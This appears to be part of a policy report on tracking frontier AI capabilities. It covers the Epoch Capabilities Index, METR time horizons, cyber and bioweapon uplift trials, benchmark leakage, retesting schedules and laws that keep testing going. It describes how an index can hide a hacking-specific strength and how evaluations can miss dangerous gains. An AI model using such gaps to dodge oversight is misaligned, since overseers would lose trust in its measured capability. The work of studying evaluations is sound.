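The first model's capability is 145.4 + 0.36/0.08, or about 150. The second's is 145.4 − 1.10/0.21, or about 140. The first model is therefore about ten points ahead, although the two have no test in common. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

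Epoch AI's index scores models relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set at 130, and GPT-5, set at 150. Epoch AI notes that a five-point gain roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. That matches METR's figure of 131 days for the period since 2023, though the agreement is partly built in, because the conversion came from comparing the index with METR's results.

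The formula also shows how a benchmark stops being useful. When the index record rose from 169 to 174 in November 2026, a model's expected score on ARC-AGI went from 99.3% to 99.8%, a difference too small to measure reliably. On WeirdML, which has a gentler slope, it went from 87% to 91%. Benchmarks with gentle slopes stay useful longer, but Epoch AI will need harder ones to keep comparing the best models. If testers stopped making harder benchmarks during a slump, new models would eventually score above 90% on nearly all the existing ones, and the index could no longer rank them.

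Combining benchmarks into a single index can also hide a dangerous strength. If a developer trained a model especially for hacking, its scores might rise sharply on two or three benchmarks and stay the same on the rest, so the index would barely move.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities directly

Officials who want to assess danger therefore also need tests of hacking and biology. In cybersecurity, evaluators can use self-contained puzzles, simulated networks or real software whose flaws nobody has found yet. Each is more realistic than the one before, and more expensive to prepare. Two models can now reliably break into AISI's Zero Energy network, so a harder test would need a security team to watch the network and respond to the attack.

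Biological capability is harder to test because evaluators can't ask people to make a pathogen. They use substitutes such as exam questions, written plans and laboratory exercises with harmless materials. The most informative design is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign some people to use a model and others to use only the internet. The uplift is the first group's success rate divided by the second's.

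In *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic described a small trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Plans by people with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those by people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Both figures had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that such help would be dangerous.

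Good plans don't guarantee success in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), from the research organisation Active Site, tested 153 novices on practical laboratory work. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is about four people against five, so we can learn almost nothing from the difference. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold uplift, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models hindered the novices, to 2.6.

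The trial was large for its kind but too small to detect a moderate effect when few participants succeed. If 5% of novices succeed without a model and 10% succeed with one, researchers need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Laboratory trials also take months, and by the time Active Site published its results in February 2026, developers had released several stronger models. The results are reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but they don't show how much a current model would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

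### How benchmarks lose their value

SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, was one of the most widely quoted tests of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The solutions to its problems were public, and models had seen some of the problems in training. Many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions.

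Faulty checks lower scores, just as leaked answers raise them. If a tenth of the checks reject every correct solution, a perfect model scores 90%. Successive models would then seem to get stuck just below 90%, and someone who already believed AI had stalled could take this as confirmation.

Evaluators find it hard to tell whether a high score reflects real skill or tasks that leaked into the model's training data. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR excluded them, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to a little over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks. METR suspects that the model is just very good at the few public tasks that account for most of the drop, which involve making a program or an AI model perform better. Keeping tasks secret reduces the risk of leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking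 whether the tasks are fair.

| Instrument | Main weakness | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Too few long tasks with measured lengths | METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Needs new benchmarks and can hide uneven abilities | Still able to rank the best models |
| SWE-bench Verified | Leaked problems and faulty checks | No longer useful for comparing the best models |
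| AISI's simulated networks | No security team defending them | Two models have solved the hardest one |
| Laboratory uplift trials | Slow, and small for rare successes | Active Site's results cover models from mid-2025 |

METR's task set was already nearly saturated by February 2026, according to its progress report. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models' research abilities were "getting harder to measure". One reason is that success on open-ended work is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include grading philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people. Adding such tasks makes it harder to sum up a model in one number, but reduces the risk of mistaking progress in coding for progress in everything.

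### Deciding when to test again

Evaluators who test only when a model worries them will test less often as concern fades. They can avoid this by committing to a schedule in advance. In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic promised new tests each time effective compute rose fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. In October 2024 it lengthened the three-month interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work.

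Evaluators need both the compute trigger and the calendar trigger. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it rises fourfold in less than seven months. If companies freeze training compute in a slump and efficiency triples each year, the same rise takes 15 months. People would still be improving the scaffolding around existing models during that time, and the calendar trigger would catch those gains. The compute trigger would catch a sudden jump in a boom.

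The safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed also has to cover progress before the next test. Suppose a government considers a model dangerous when its time horizon for network intrusion reaches 16 hours. If horizons double every six months and tests take place every six months, protections should start at a measured horizon of eight hours. If a test could also underestimate the horizon by half, protections should start at four. But if the test turns out to be accurate, companies will have paid for protections about a year before they needed them. Better tests would justify a smaller buffer.

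### Testing old models again

A new score usually reflects both a new model and new scaffolding. Evaluators can separate the two by running the previous model in the new scaffolding. If last year's model broke into 30 of 100 test networks at the time and breaks into 42 with today's scaffolding, the scaffolding has added 12 points since the model's release. If the new model breaks into 55 with the same scaffolding, the other 13 points come from the new model. In a slump with few new models, the gain from scaffolding might be the only sign that dangerous capabilities were still growing.

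Old models can be hard to obtain unless their weights are open. When METR expanded its set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were too weak to matter, but some were no longer publicly available. A developer that shut down old models to save money would make this problem worse, unless it kept copies for testers.

Even changing the testing software can affect the results. METR ran the same tasks in its old software and in a system developed by AISI, and GPT-4o's estimated time horizon was about nine minutes in the old software and six in AISI's. The confidence intervals overlapped, but GPT-4o and o3 both succeeded significantly more often in the old software. Testers who switch systems can run some models in both, so that nobody mistakes the effect of the switch for a fall in capability.

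### Access to unreleased models

Evaluators need access to models that the public can't use and permission to publish what they find, but they don't always get both. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

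Naam considers this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its own pace of progress soon. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how it uses AI in research could speed up every other developer. But the redactions mean readers have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. During a slump, an official who cited the report would have little evidence to show a sceptical minister. Government evaluators could inspect the hidden evidence confidentially, though the public would still have to trust them.

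### Forecasts and unwelcome results

A forecast recorded in advance makes it harder for people to reinterpret the evidence to suit the mood. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits Cotra's forecast, which gave a 20% chance that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that changed her mind had a very wide margin of error, so she may have overreacted, but readers can check that against her recorded numbers.

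Governments could do the same before a slump. Suppose the best horizon is 16 hours. Evaluators might expect 64 hours in a year if progress continues and about 16 if it stalls, and agree to treat anything above 32 as continued progress. They should measure the old and new models on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues noted in the original paper that errors in time horizons are similar across models, because a set of unusually easy tasks lengthens every model's measured horizon. Comparing two models on one set of tasks is therefore more reliable than judging either result alone.

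Tracking capability apart from sentiment only works if evaluators publish disappointing results too. An evaluator that published only record scores would show a rising trend even if most new models were worse than the old ones. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Such corrections make its reports of rapid progress more believable.

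Missing results can also mislead. METR's list contains no new measurements between 8 May 2026 and the November update, and METR names Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not measured. Someone looking at the chart in October might have concluded that progress had stopped in the spring. A note explaining each gap would take little effort and prevent that mistake.

### Who has to keep testing

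Most of these practices are voluntary. State laws focus more on making companies report on safety than on prescribing tests. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois as transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026 and said that Congress and the president should pass something similar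 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

| Arrangement | What it provides | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | State legislators, or Congress by overriding state laws |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | State legislators or Congress |
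| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | State legislators or Congress |
| EU AI Act | Testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, reports of serious incidents | EU lawmakers, or the European Commission by enforcing it weakly |
| Company frameworks | Whatever tests each company promises | The company |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | The companies or the president |
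| UK and US testing institutes | Government tests of frontier models | Ministers or Congress, through the budget |

The EU AI Act is the only law in the table that directly requires developers to evaluate dangerous models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice also agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, which gives officials something close to a fixed review schedule.

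The Illinois audits will examine companies' safety practices. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without asking whether those tests were hard enough. The audits would still make it more difficult for a company to quietly stop testing during a slump.

The revenue threshold in New York's law could weaken the law in a crash. If a developer's revenue fell from $600 million to $400 million, it could no longer be subject to the law's main requirements, even though its models were as capable as before. The largest developers earn far more than that, so this matters mainly for smaller companies, including ones that release strong open-weight models and earn little from them.

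### Promises and yearly budgets

A company can change its own framework whenever it likes. But California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, and a developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could still reduce its testing to save money, but it would have to do so openly.

It can also be unclear when a company has reached one of its own thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold that Anthropic adopted in July 2026. It is met when capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment of Anthropic, thought the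 company had probably met it already. Anthropic decides whether it has met the threshold, and outsiders can't check because most of the evidence is redacted.

The White House accord depends on continued support from six companies and a president. Any of them could stop supporting it without approval from Congress. The deadlines that followed the November sell-off are encouraging, but missing one would carry no legal penalty.

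Government testing bodies are more independent of the companies but depend on public money. Britain set up AISI's predecessor with an initial £100 million in 2023. In March 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute that later became CAISI. Neither government passed a law to create its institute, so either could shrink or close it without repealing one. Peters and Hogwood found that agencies outlast public enthusiasm, but a surviving agency may lack the money to build new tests. It could then keep publishing reports for years while its old tests became too easy to measure further progress.

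METR, an independent evaluator, relies partly on donations, which could fall in a crash, as Todd warned, just when other people had stopped paying attention. A reserve covering two or three years of testing would help, as would long-term government contracts that specify how often evaluators must test.

A change of mood could undo company promises and the White House accord within days. Budgets usually last until the next spending decision. State laws would take longer to repeal, though Congress could override them all at once. The EU AI Act would take longest because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on any change. In every case, enforcement could weaken much sooner than a repeal could pass.

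### The objection that fixed rules go stale

Binding rules can become outdated because AI changes faster than legislation. A 2024 law requiring companies to report their scores on SWE-bench Verified would have been almost useless within two years. Technical definitions have the same problem. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If training efficiency triples every year, developers could match such a model two years later with about 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover the new one.

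Lawmakers can reduce the problem by writing the duty to test into law and leaving the details to people who can update them. A law might require an independent test every six months with a stated minimum budget, and let a technical body choose the tasks. California's SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, although only the legislature can adopt them.

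If a law lets officials choose the tests, those officials may also lose interest in AI. When nobody updates the law, a limit based on training compute becomes too lenient, because increasingly capable models fall below it. A limit based on a fixed hacking test becomes too strict, because eventually every new model passes the test and needs extra safeguards. A law could use a hacking test and keep it in force until officials approve a harder one. Companies would then have a strong reason to remind officials who neglected to update it.
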